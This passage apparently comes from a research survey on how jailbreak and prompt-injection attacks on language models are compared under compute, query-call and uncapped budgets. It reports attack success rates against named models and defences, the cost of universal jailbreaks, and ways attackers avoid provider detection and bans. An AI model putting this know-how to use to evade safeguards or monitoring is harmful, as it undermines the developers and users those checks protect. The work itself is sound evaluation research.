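Because of the ten-query limit, "not reached" in the GCG column means that ten steps weren't enough. Ten steps with 128 trials each make 1,280 trials, 0.5% of the attack's standard 256,000. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG for 250 steps against a version of Llama 2 7B with stronger safety training. With 50 sampled replies per request, its success rate rose from 4% with the suffixes from step 5 to 52% with those from step 250.

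The ten-query limit also gave the attacks unequal compute. Based on the worked example, ten GCG steps use as much compute as 68 template attempts. The template curves stop long before that point, so they don't show how well the template attack would have done with as much compute as GCG. The extra compute might have helped little, since there are only eight templates and later attempts mostly repeat them.

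### Which attacks get the most from their compute

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, fitted curves to the relation between FLOPs and success for four kinds of attack: gradient-style optimisation, self-refinement prompting, selection from many samples, and genetic search. They used a saturating exponential, which rises quickly at first and then approaches a ceiling. A simple version is

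S(C) = S_max × (1 − e^(−C/C₀))

where S_max is the ceiling and C₀ sets how much compute it takes to get near it. Suppose one attack has a ceiling of 60% and a C₀ of 10 TFLOPs, and another has a ceiling of 90% and a C₀ of 100. At 20 TFLOPs, the first leads by 52% to 16%. At 200, the second leads by 78% to 60%. Two fitted numbers per attack are enough to show such a reversal, which a comparison at one budget would miss.

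Wang and colleagues found that prompting methods usually achieved more per FLOP than optimisation methods. To find out why, they started both kinds of attack from the same state and found that the prompting methods made more progress in the next update. They also found misinformation easier to elicit than other harms. Their ranking of attacks agrees with the table above, where PAIR needs less compute than GCG on every target for which both reach 50%.

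Boreiko and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in 2024. They tested ten models with a safety-oriented system prompt and a filter that rejected very unnatural text. The best attack, a random search over suffixes, averaged 82% success, compared with 24% for GCG and 13% for PAIR. Differences in setup help reconcile the two results. The random search places its suffix inside a hand-written template, and writing that template adds no FLOPs. GCG also ran with close to its usual settings instead of for ten steps. A ranking at equal FLOPs therefore applies to particular versions of the attacks over a particular range of budgets, not to "optimisation" and "prompting" in general.

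An attack's success rate at equal FLOPs also depends on how it divides compute between searching for a prompt and sampling replies. A standard GCG run generates a single reply after the search, which takes less than 0.01% of the total compute. Beyer and colleagues calculate that one GCG step uses as much compute as generating 92 replies of 256 tokens. They moved compute from the search to sampling and, at equal FLOPs, raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points across the attacks they tested. In some settings, they matched the original success rate with about a hundredth of the compute. An attack that does worse at equal FLOPs under its default settings may therefore just be dividing its compute badly.

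A FLOPs limit can also set the number of samples directly. In *Jailbreaking the Matrix*, Pramanik, Jha and colleagues (2026) let each rival attack generate N replies per request, choosing N so that that attack's total compute stayed within what their own attack had used on the same request.

### Trained attackers and targets of different sizes

*Risk Under Pressure* doesn't include an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose that for each candidate, an attacker model with 1.5 billion parameters reads and writes 1,000 tokens, and a target model with 8 billion parameters reads and writes 2,000. Generating the candidate takes 3 TFLOPs, and learning from it takes a forward and a backward pass, or about 9 more. The target's response takes 32, and a simple text check for success takes almost none. The total is about 44 TFLOPs per candidate, and the target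 uses nearly three quarters of it. Training on 19,200 candidates, the number in the prompt-injection schedule of Shah and colleagues, would take about 845,000 TFLOPs. Evaluators would still have to decide how to spread that compute over later requests.

Against a target with 1.7 billion parameters, the same candidate would require about 19 TFLOPs. Matching total FLOPs would then give the attacker about 45,000 candidates instead of 19,200. The smaller model might look less robust only because it faced more than twice as many candidates.

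Beyer and colleagues compare models by matching FLOPs divided by the number of parameters, so that small models aren't at a disadvantage and the method stays close to earlier studies, which usually matched the number of iterations. Dividing by size gives each model roughly the same number of attempts, adjusted for length. So even researchers who favour FLOPs for comparing attacks may prefer something closer to a common schedule for comparing target models. Strict FLOPs matching answers the narrower question of how much hardware someone would need to break each model.

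### Closed models and exposure

Companies often keep the size of a closed model secret, which is one reason *Fair ASR* counts calls instead of FLOPs. If an outsider can only guess that a model uses between 50 and 500 billion parameters per token, a 250-token reply could take from 25 to 250 TFLOPs. The company may also run filters or generate hidden reasoning that the outsider can't count. The unknown size matters less when two attacks use only target calls, because it cancels out and token counts are enough to rank them. It matters a great deal when one attack relies on the target and the other on the attacker's own hardware.

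FLOPs are also only a rough guide to time and money. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a factor specific to the hardware or contract converts them into energy, GPU-hours or dollars. That factor can differ between attacks on the same machine. A processor can score 128 suffixes together, but it must generate a reply one token at a time, often spending much of that time waiting for data from memory. Beyer and colleagues note that their FLOP savings become comparable time savings only if the attacker generates many replies in parallel and uses other techniques to speed up generation.

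Attacks that use equal FLOPs can also differ greatly in how much the company running the target sees. In the worked example, one GCG step uses 246 TFLOPs, which is enough for about 61 template attempts if the attacker reads the replies without a judge. Those attempts would leave about 61 harmful requests in the company's logs. GCG needs the model's weights, so the attacker runs it on a copy they control, and the company sees none of it.

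An attacker without the weights can run the search on another model and send only the result to the real target. When Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised suffixes on Qwen2.5-0.5B and tried them on Qwen3-8B, the attack succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. Success levelled off early, which limits this kind of attack, but the company running the target can't see nearly all of the computation. If it suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests, it could stop the 61 template attempts early on, but it couldn't interrupt a search on the attacker's own machine.

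## Matching attacks by calls to the target model

Some researchers compare attacks at an equal number of calls to the target model, which are the part of an attack that the company running the model can see. *Fair ASR*, by Zhida He, Xiaoyu Wen and colleagues, develops this rule for black-box attacks, which use only the target's text output.

### Why count calls?

Every black-box attack has to call the target, while attacker models and judges are optional. Anyone can count these calls exactly, even to a closed model. The team adds that access to the target is scarce, because companies watch for abuse and limit how often people can call their models.

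Limits on call volume are fairly loose. Under Anthropic's *Rate limits*, developers on the lowest standard tier can make up to 4,000 calls a minute to Claude Haiku 5.5 and receive up to 400,000 tokens a minute in reply. If replies average 1,000 tokens, the token limit allows 400 calls a minute. At that rate, making 100 calls for each of 200 harmful requests would take 50 minutes, though new accounts may start with lower limits.

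Penalties for suspicious requests are a better reason to treat calls as scarce. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a system that sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk levels gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* lists attempts to get around safety filters among the reasons for a warning. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated policy violations as grounds for a ban, and its *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* advises developers to consider banning repeat offenders from their own applications. These policies don't set a fixed limit of 20 or 100 calls, so the budgets in published studies are conventions.

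### Equal iterations are not equal calls

Studies often match a looser unit than calls. Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers, in *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, gave three attacks 500 iterations per request against Llama 3.1 8B. They used 18 requests from HarmBench. An iteration meant something different for each attack:

- AttnGCG is a variant of the gradient search GCG. One iteration is one search step, and the target writes a response only after the last step.
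- GPTFuzzer uses an attacker model to vary a pool of jailbreak templates. One iteration produces one template and tries it on all 18 requests.
- PAPILLON writes templates for a particular request. One iteration tries one template on that request.

| | AttnGCG | GPTFuzzer | PAPILLON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests broken, out of 18 | 1 | 15 | 4 |
| Target calls | no count given | 9,000 | 6,600 |
| Calls to a paid model | none | 1,709 | 16,858 |
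| Paid tokens | none | 988,160 | 3,788,181 |
| API bill | none | $0.47 | $2.70 |
| Running time | 6 h 26 min | 3 h 9 min | 5 h 47 min |

As described, AttnGCG needs only one written response per request, or 18 in total, yet it ran the longest and used up to 42 GB of GPU memory. Counting only target calls would greatly understate its compute. GPTFuzzer and PAPILLON had the same maximum of 9,000 target calls, but PAPILLON made about 2.6 paid calls for each target call and GPTFuzzer made about 0.2. The API bill per broken request was 3 cents for GPTFuzzer and 68 cents for PAPILLON. With only 18 requests the success rates are rough, but the gap between 15 and 4 is too large to attribute to the chance selection of requests. GPTFuzzer also started with 25 templates written by people, and none of these measures include that work.

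PAPILLON must have made fewer than the allowed 500 calls on some of the requests it failed. It failed on 14, which at 500 calls each would have taken 7,000 calls, more than it made altogether. The attacker model sometimes refused to write a template, which used up part of the allowance. PAPILLON also stops when its own judge reports a success, even if the judge used for the final score later disagrees. An attack that stops on a false success loses the rest of its budget, so the same judge should be used for stopping and for final scoring.

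Papers use "query" as inconsistently as "iteration". *Break Me If You Can* (2026) includes calls to the attacker model in its query count and reports averages per successful jailbreak. In *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), ASR@1 allows one conversation of up to five turns, which means up to five target calls. The rewording attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested uses the target itself to reword the request and check for refusals. They limited the attack to 25 responses per request, but the company would also receive the rewording and checking calls.

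### How ASR@B works

Under the *Fair ASR* rule, each independently generated response from the target counts as one call, even if several arrive in one batch. Refusals, blocked responses and failed generations also count. An attack can learn from earlier responses, but each call contains only the current prompt, so the protocol doesn't cover multi-turn conversations.

Each harmful request gets a budget of B calls to the target model. The program judges every response and stops at the first success, or after B calls if nothing succeeds. The attack success rate at B calls (ASR@B) is the share of requests for which the attack succeeds within that budget. Recording how many calls each success took also gives the rate at every smaller budget without further runs.

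The second measure, average target calls (ATC), records how quickly an attack succeeds. A request broken on call b contributes b, and one that never breaks contributes B. Suppose B is 100 and three of four requests break on calls 2, 10 and 50. ASR@100 is then 75%, and ATC is (2 + 10 + 50 + 100) / 4 = 40.5. ATC can also be read off the curve:

ATC = the sum of (1 − ASR@b) for b from 0 to B − 1, where ASR@0 = 0

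This holds because the attack makes call b + 1 only for requests that are still unbroken after b calls. ATC therefore has a minimum. If 29% of requests survive 100 calls, those requests alone contribute 29 to the average. Five of the published averages, all from repeat runs with a second attacker model, are below their minimum. One entry for GPT-4o, for example, lists an ASR of 71% and an ATC of 18.1. The searches may have reached their own configured limits and stopped before using all 100 calls.

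For attacks with a fixed set of K templates, the team tries each template once, with the target's randomness turned off, so there is nothing left to try after K calls. ASR@B therefore equals ASR@K for any budget B of K or more calls, and the team reports no ATC. With the target's usual randomness, repeating a template could still bring new successes, so the lack of improvement after K calls partly reflects the test settings.

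### Rankings at different budgets

The team ran 11 attacks on two Llama 3.1 models, two gpt-oss models and GPT-4o. CodeAttack, CipherChat and DeepInception use fixed templates. Best-of-N sends altered copies of the request. The other seven search for better prompts using an attacker model, which had 7 billion parameters in these tests. They include PAIR and TAP. TAP develops several lines of revision at once and drops the weak ones.

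On HarmBench's 200 requests, the best attack at 5 calls was not always the best at 100. Against Llama-3.1-8B, TAP led best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after 5 calls, but best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. The early lead is 34 requests. The later one is only nine, which could be partly luck. But the same crossover appears in the averages over all five targets on JailbreakBench's 100 requests:

| Attack | ASR@1 | ASR@5 | ASR@10 | ASR@30 | ASR@100 | ATC |
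|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% | 4.5 |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% | 46.4 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% | 40.5 |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% | 39.0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 6.8% | 26.6% | 34.4% | 44.6% | 60.6% | 50.8 |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% | 54.7 |
| AutoDAN | 2.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 33.8% | 44.2% | 81.3 |
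| GPTFuzzer | 5.6% | 17.4% | 23.6% | 30.2% | 39.8% | 68.5 |

TAP and best-of-N have the same average success rate at 30 calls, but TAP has a lower ATC because its successes come earlier. PAIR ranks last at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. Results vary widely between targets. After 100 calls, TAP succeeds more often than best-of-N on GPT-4o (87% vs. 57%) but less often on gpt-oss-120b (31% vs. 74%).

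Simple attacks did well under this rule. On HarmBench, CodeAttack's eight templates averaged 90.7% and CipherChat's five averaged 88.5%. ReNeLLM averaged 98.7%, best-of-N 81.3% and TAP 70.3%. Rainbow Teaming averaged 65.9%, which includes a score of zero on gpt-oss-120b. Against that same target, it reached 47% on JailbreakBench and 22% on HarmBench with the other attacker model. The zero looks like a failed run, and replacing it with 22% would bring Rainbow Teaming level with TAP.

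ReNeLLM's lead doesn't hold on newer models. With 20 calls and GPT-4o as the judge, ReNeLLM succeeded on 31% of requests to GPT-5, compared with 50% for TAP. Across GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two attacks were almost tied at about 35%.

Budget size matters most on targets that resist attack. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) introduces a search attack and reports its success rate at 5, 10, 20 and 40 calls. On five open models, going from 10 calls to 40 raised the average success rate only from 84.4% to 86.8%. On Claude Haiku 5.5, going from 5 calls to 40 raised the success rate from 14% to 31%.

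The ranking of multi-turn attacks can also change with the budget. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared attacks with up to 50 interactions and with up to 10. Against GPT-4o, XTeaming had a higher success rate than Crescendo at the larger budget (87.9% to 74.2%) but a lower one at the smaller budget (71.7% to 79.3%). Crescendo did better with fewer interactions, which can't happen when both rates come from one run, as they do with ASR@B. The smaller-budget setting also limited retries and banned restarts, so the number of calls is not the only possible cause of the reversal.

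### Calls made before the attack

Some attacks make exploratory calls to the target before they start on a request. AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library of strategies over four warm-up rounds, and *Fair ASR* states that responses from these rounds count towards the budget. Rainbow Teaming first fills an archive of 64 cells with attack prompts. For this attack, *Fair ASR* gives only the general rule that exploration calls count and does not specify how the archive's calls were divided among the requests.

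If each request's total included one call per cell before its own attack began, no attack could succeed before call 65. Yet in the results, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 24.4% of requests within five calls. Either successes during archive-building count, or the calls used to build the archive are divided among the requests, or the total leaves out some calls. Dividing the calls would be reasonable, but the number of calls per request would then depend on how many requests the test contains. The problem is larger for attackers trained by reinforcement learning, which make thousands of calls before the first test case.

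Fitting such an attack into a small budget can also weaken it. *Not All Turns Matter* cuts AutoDAN-Turbo to one warm-up round to make target calls roughly equal across methods. If an attack does badly after such a cut, the cause could be too little experience to draw on rather than a weak method. For this reason, *Jailbreak Foundry* keeps each attack's original settings and instead plots success against the average number of tokens per query. A curve up to 100 calls can also understate how well an attack would do with five, though less severely, because an attacker who knew they had only five calls might skip the warm-up.

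### Is the attacker's own compute free?

One objection to matching attacks by target calls is that it doesn't limit the work an attacker can do between calls. ReNeLLM's results depend on such work. Before it calls the target, it rewrites each request with an attacker model, uses another model to check whether the result still reads as harmful, and rewrites it again if not, up to ten times.

*Fair ASR* therefore reports attacker calls separately from target calls, because a total would hide which resource an attack depends on. The table shows the smallest target-call limit at which each attack succeeds on 60% or 90% of JailbreakBench requests against Llama-3.1-8B, and the average number of attacker calls per request at that limit.

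| Attack | Target-call limit for 60% | Attacker calls | Target-call limit for 90% | Attacker calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 | not reached | – |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 14 | 17.2 | not reached | – |
| GPTFuzzer | 53 | 29.6 | not reached | – |

AutoDAN-Turbo and GPTFuzzer are clearly inefficient at 60%, since Rainbow Teaming needs fewer calls of both kinds. The choice among the top four depends on what each kind of call costs. PAIR writes one prompt per target call, so at its limit of 13 it should average about 7.1 calls of each kind. ReNeLLM makes one target call and 17.5 attacker calls. If a target call costs t and an attacker call costs a, ReNeLLM is cheaper when

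t + 17.5a < 7.1t + 7.1a

which means when a target call costs more than about 1.7 attacker calls. That is very likely for a small attacker model and a large hosted target that might ban the account. It is less clear when someone runs both models on their own hardware.

The second axis still leaves out some of the attacker's work. The team excludes calls to judges and to the model that checks ReNeLLM's rewrites, so the count understates how much compute ReNeLLM uses. A call to a 7-billion-parameter attacker also counts the same as a call to one ten times larger. The team acknowledges that target calls don't capture tokens, prices or the work of writing templates. For open models, also reporting FLOPs would account for the excluded calls and the differences in attacker size.

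Counting attacker and target calls separately helped the team design a more efficient attack, ReCode, which makes exactly one attacker call per target call. With a budget of 20 target calls, ReCode succeeded on 85% of requests against GPT-5 and averaged 7.2 calls of each kind. The team chose ReCode's components after seeing which attacks did well on the same benchmark, so an independent set of requests would be a fairer test.

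### Flagged calls

Counting calls also treats a harmless-looking request and an obviously harmful one as equal. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, objected to this practice in research on image filters. They proposed the cost

total queries × base cost + flagged queries × penalty

where a flagged query is one that the filter identifies as bad. Because the penalty differs between systems, they recommend reporting both counts. Some of their attacks cut flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 while making 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) replies that millions of cheap queries are expensive too, so an attack should minimise the whole sum.

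The *Fair ASR* results on Claude Sonnet 4.6 show how much the distinction can matter for language models. ReCode made 1,580 calls, and a content filter stopped 40.4% of them, or about 638. A version without one of ReCode's components made 1,198 calls, and the filter stopped 15.1%, or about 181. The simpler version used 24% fewer calls and triggered 72% fewer filter responses, yet it succeeded on 57 requests, compared with 46 for ReCode. An attacker worried about a ban would care more about the drop in filter responses than the drop in calls.

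Flagged calls can also change the target during a test. Anthropic may temporarily make its filters more sensitive for users who repeatedly violate its policies, according to *Our approach to user safety*. The eightieth call from an account could then face stricter filters than the first, so the order in which a researcher runs two attacks could affect which one looks better. Using a separate account for each attack, with the provider's permission, would remove this bias.

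## Giving each attack as much as it needs

Common schedules, FLOP totals and call limits all cap the attack, and a longer attack might have succeeded where the capped one failed. Some researchers therefore reject a common cap. Those who treat robustness as a worst-case property judge a defence by its result against the strongest attacker, so they say testers shouldn't limit the attacker's budget artificially. Others worry that a cap distorts the attack, so they run each method with the settings its inventors chose, even if one method then uses far more compute than another.

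### The worst-case view

The worst-case argument comes from earlier research on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier choose the wrong label. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference and broke six completely and one partially. They argued that it makes no sense to restrict an attacker's computation artificially, for example to fewer than several thousand iterations. They don't count a defence as more robust because it takes ten seconds to break instead of one. A tenfold increase is small by the standards of encryption, where adding just over three bits to a key has the same effect and modern keys commonly have 128 bits or more.

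One of the nine defences randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers attacked it using a small set of these random patterns, and the classifier was still 32.8% accurate. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues sampled patterns at random during the attack instead of trying to cover them all, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

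*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises testers to assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker who spends as long as the best attack takes. It also advises them to tune attacks to the defence, since default settings were chosen for older targets. Because every test has to stop somewhere, the paper recommends checking that the attack has converged. Testers plot success against the number of iterations, confirm that the curve levels off, and then double the iterations to see whether success rises. On common image benchmarks, attacks that use gradients generally converge within 1,000 iterations, but some cases have needed a million.

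This advice is still in use. AutoAttack, a set of attacks for testing image classifiers, includes automatic convergence checks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists these checks among the reasons AutoAttack is popular.

More iterations don't help much if the attack is wrong for the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), almost all of which had already faced attacks meant to be adaptive. One of them, k-Winners-Take-All, makes the classifier's output jump after tiny changes to the image, so gradients don't reliably show the attacker which changes will work. Its designers had run attacks for only 20 to 40 steps and reported 50.0% accuracy for the strongest version of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues tried a standard attack with 400 steps, but it seemed to succeed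 only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random changes to the image at each of 100 steps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

That attack takes about two million gradient computations per image, 5,000 times as many as the 400-step run, so a cap near the original budget would have ruled it out. But running the standard attack for more steps might not have broken the defence, because the attack also had to change.

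A cap is especially hard to justify for models whose weights are public. *A Few Steps Further* points out that researchers usually test defences against malicious fine-tuning with a fixed training budget, even though an attacker who holds the weights can keep training.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues applied the worst-case view to language models in October 2025, in a paper later published at the USENIX Security conference. Their stated aim was to study whether a defence works, not "how hard it is to break". For each of the 12 defences, they chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed.

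They used reinforcement learning against four defences. An attacker model reads the published description of the defence and proposes an attack text. It then sees the target's output and a score, and revises its text over five rounds. The session's result is the best score from any round. The team ran 32 sessions per case, or 160 target responses, and updated the attacker with GRPO. Shah and colleagues used a similar five-round attack with eight sessions.

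The trained attacker succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO, a prompt optimised to resist jailbreaks, and on 100% against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model further. It also succeeded in every case against StruQ, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. It evaded Data Sentinel, a detector that checks whether an input has hijacked the model, and made the target do a different task with over 80% accuracy.

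For the other eight defences, which protect AI agents from prompt injection, the team used an evolutionary search. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a selection of earlier attempts with feedback and writes eight new ones. Even this study capped the search, at 800 queries per case. The table shows the results for two target models on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a test suite for agents. The Protect AI row leaves out cases in which the attack couldn't succeed because the filter had removed the secret the attack was meant to steal. The figure beside each success rate is the median number of queries to the first success, counting only cases in which the search succeeded.

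| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100%; 13 | 75%; 58 |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 99%; 14 | 47%; 73.5 |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 95%; 14 | 69%; 38 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 90%; 30 | 81%; 81 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 71%; 46 | 49%; 82 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 94%; 21 | 75%; 45 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 90%; 22 | 56%; 76 |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares) | 89%; 20 | 71%; 110 |

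The eighth defence, MetaSecAlign, is a specially trained version of Llama 3.3 70B. The search broke it in 96% of cases, compared with the 2% its developers had reported for a fixed attack.

The successes on Gemini took a median of only 13 or 14 queries, so if each candidate takes one query, the search typically succeeded in its second batch of eight. A generous query budget therefore explains little of the high success rates on this model, and the attacker's ability to adapt probably mattered more. Knowledge of the defence mattered too. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search broke MELON in 76% of cases without information about how MELON worked and in 95% with that information. These query counts leave out the work of the model that writes the candidates and the one that scores them.

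The reported success rate of over 90% against most defences also depends on the target model. On GPT-5 Mini, the search never got above 81% against any of these defences. But it reached only 75% with no defence, so much of the resistance comes from the model itself. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget, such as several parallel runs per case, would bring high success rates here too. They didn't test this, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

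The search had mostly stopped improving, but human attackers still did better. The team ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, which overlapped with the search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. For every combination, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. The comparison favours the humans, since many people tried each combination and the search had one run. Even so, the best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%.

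### What an uncapped attack can't establish

An uncapped attack can refute a claim of robustness. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. A failed attack shows only that this team failed with the methods and effort it used.

Uncapped results also don't show which attacks are more efficient. Against RPO, the trained attacker succeeded on 98% of requests and the gradient search GCG on 96%. Since the team didn't match the attacks' budgets, the two figures don't show which one needed less compute.

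Comparing defences is just as difficult. Nasr and colleagues say their figures aren't necessarily comparable across defences, because the benchmarks differ. The AgentDojo table is closer to a fair comparison, since every row uses the same search and limit of 800 queries, and all rows except Protect AI use the same cases. On Gemini, PIGuard clearly blocked more attacks than the other defences, but it also cut the agent's success at ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%. The team reports large variation between runs of the search, so smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

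A literally unlimited budget would make almost any randomised system fail. Tramèr and colleagues found an image classifier with random internal steps that mislabelled even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier mislabelled it. At 5% per try, 45 independent tries give a 90% chance of success. Repeated sampling exploits the randomness of language models in the same way.

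One solution is to leave the search unlimited but require the attack it finds to work reliably. For some randomised defences, Athalye and colleagues also measured the share of altered images that fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. For a language model, testers could require the best attack text from a long search to succeed in most of ten fresh attempts. They would still need to report results from ordinary repeated sampling separately, because some attackers need only one harmful answer.

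### Running each attack at its original settings

*Jailbreak Foundry* runs each attack with the settings from its own paper, because a common query or token limit might "change the intended operating point of the method". It uses AI agents to turn published papers into working attack code. The team reproduced 30 attacks this way and ran them against ten models, with the same set of harmful requests and GPT-4o as the judge.

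A tight cap can make an attack look weaker than it is. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, tested attackers that watch how an AI agent responds and change their approach over several rounds. When the team counted only the first round, which left no chance to adapt, the attackers succeeded 0% to 1% of the time.

But keeping the original settings also keeps the original differences in budget. One of the 30 attacks, Past-Tense, rewrites a request up to 20 times, while DeepInception sends a single prompt. Across all ten models, attacks that revise their prompts using the target's replies averaged 60.3% success, compared with 49.4% for attacks that adapt without seeing those replies. The results don't show whether the gap comes from the feedback or from extra attempts.

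The team therefore also plots each attack's success rate against the average number of tokens it uses per query. PAIR and GTA have high success rates but use far more tokens than ReNeLLM, EquaCode and AIR, which achieve competitive rates. Readers can use the plot to identify an attack that uses more tokens than another and succeeds less often. They can't use it to choose between an attack that uses few tokens and a more successful one that uses many, because each attack appears as a single point. The plot doesn't show how PAIR would do if it stopped early, or how much ReNeLLM would gain from more tokens. Showing this would require a curve for each attack, like the ones *Fair ASR* draws for target calls.

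Settings chosen for one target may also be too weak for another. When the team reproduced TAP's published result on GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 86% of requests. With the same settings, it succeeded on none against GPT-5.1. In the *Fair ASR* experiments, TAP reached 50% on GPT-5 within 20 calls. The two GPT-5 tests used different versions of the model and differed in other ways, so the settings may not explain the gap. Still, a score of zero at the original settings is weak evidence that the method can't break the model.

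The original settings can be hard to recover, too, because papers often leave out details such as retries and default values. For five attacks, the team compared versions built from the paper alone with versions that also drew on the official code. Average success was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the papers. Another reproduction, of SATA-MLM, succeeded on 88% of requests, compared with the published 68%. The team attributes the higher rate partly to stronger retries, so the "matched" version probably had a larger budget than the original.

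### Does raising the cost count as protection?

Under the strict worst-case view, a defence gets no credit for increasing the computation an attack needs. Nasr and colleagues accept that security can rest on computational difficulty, as in cryptography, but only when an attack would need more computation than current technology can deliver. A defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours doesn't meet that standard. A few days of computation can also be cheap. At a rental price of $3 an hour, three days on one GPU cost $216, and the attacker can share the resulting text with anyone.

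The counter-argument is that real attackers have limited money, skill and patience, and many useful security measures work by exhausting them. *Broken Gates* (2026), a study of captchas, the tests websites use to keep out bots, describes their security as resting entirely on making automated access cost more than it is worth. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they recommend filters as a limited layer of protection against unsophisticated attackers.

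Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated this cost in dollars for four commercial models. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques on each model. They looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only lower bounds on the cost for those models. The cost of breaking the models varied more than a hundredfold, a difference that would disappear if the test measured only whether an attacker could eventually succeed.

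These costs depend heavily on the attacker's skill. When experts chose the combinations, 385 of 500 were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 of 500 for Gemini, compared with 63 and 18 of the 1,000 random ones. An expert's combination was about 12 times as likely to work on Grok and 26 times as likely to work on Gemini. The expert's time also costs money, but someone who already has the skill could probably pay much less than $58 or $278. The lower bounds for the other two models apply only to the team's random search, which excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses. A claim about the minimum cost of breaking a defence is therefore also a worst-case claim, and testing it requires a serious search for cheaper attacks.

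How often the attacker has to pay also matters. *Broken Gates* distinguishes the one-time cost of getting past a defence from costs that recur with each attempt. If a $278 jailbreak works for 1,000 requests before the developer blocks it, the search costs about 28 cents per request. A defence that forced a new search for every request would protect much better, even if each search cost less than $278.

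As Timm and colleagues point out, an attacker stopped by one model's safeguards may also find another model that helps. Making one model harder to break protects its developer from being the source of the harm, but does less to prevent the harm itself while a comparable model remains easy to break.

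## What a flat reward curve can mean

People who run an attack until more effort stops helping usually look for a flat curve, meaning that the success rate or the attacker's average reward no longer rises as the budget grows. But a curve can also be flat when the attack could still improve a lot, or when it has never made any progress.

### Repeated sampling slows down without stopping

Repeated sampling is the simplest case, because the attack itself never changes. Since requests differ in difficulty, the easy ones break first and progress slows. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* found that success then follows a power law, which Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, write as

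−log(ASR@N) ≈ a × N^(−b)

where a and b depend on the attack, the target and the judge. When ASR@N is close to 1, the left side is almost equal to the share of requests that remain unbroken.

Feng and colleagues derive the same shape from an assumption about the requests. They suppose that the chance of success per attempt varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. For large N, the unbroken share then falls in proportion to N^(−α), where a small α means that many requests have a chance close to zero. Their method, SABER, estimates α from a small number of attempts, n, and projects to a larger number, N:

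unbroken share at N ≈ unbroken share at n × (n/N)^α

Suppose 30% of requests survive 100 attempts and α is 0.4. About 12% then survive 1,000 attempts and 5% survive 10,000. On an ordinary plot, this curve looks finished long before it is. Going from 1,000 to 1,100 attempts raises the success rate by less than half a percentage point, but going on to 10,000 raises it by seven. (A smaller α means slower growth. One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but its formulas are clear.)

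The team tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two targets and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.7 points. The average error was 12.0 points for a simpler method that treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate, and so assumes that an attack with no successes in 100 attempts at a request will never succeed on it. For an attack that randomly changes letters and capitals, tested on GPT-4.1-mini, the simpler method predicted 77% and SABER predicted 89%. The true figure was 93%.

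However, SABER can't detect a real ceiling. Its beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so the projected success rate always approaches 100% as attempts increase. If a filter always blocked a fifth of the requests, the projection would eventually be too high. The team tested projections only up to about ten times the measured budget.

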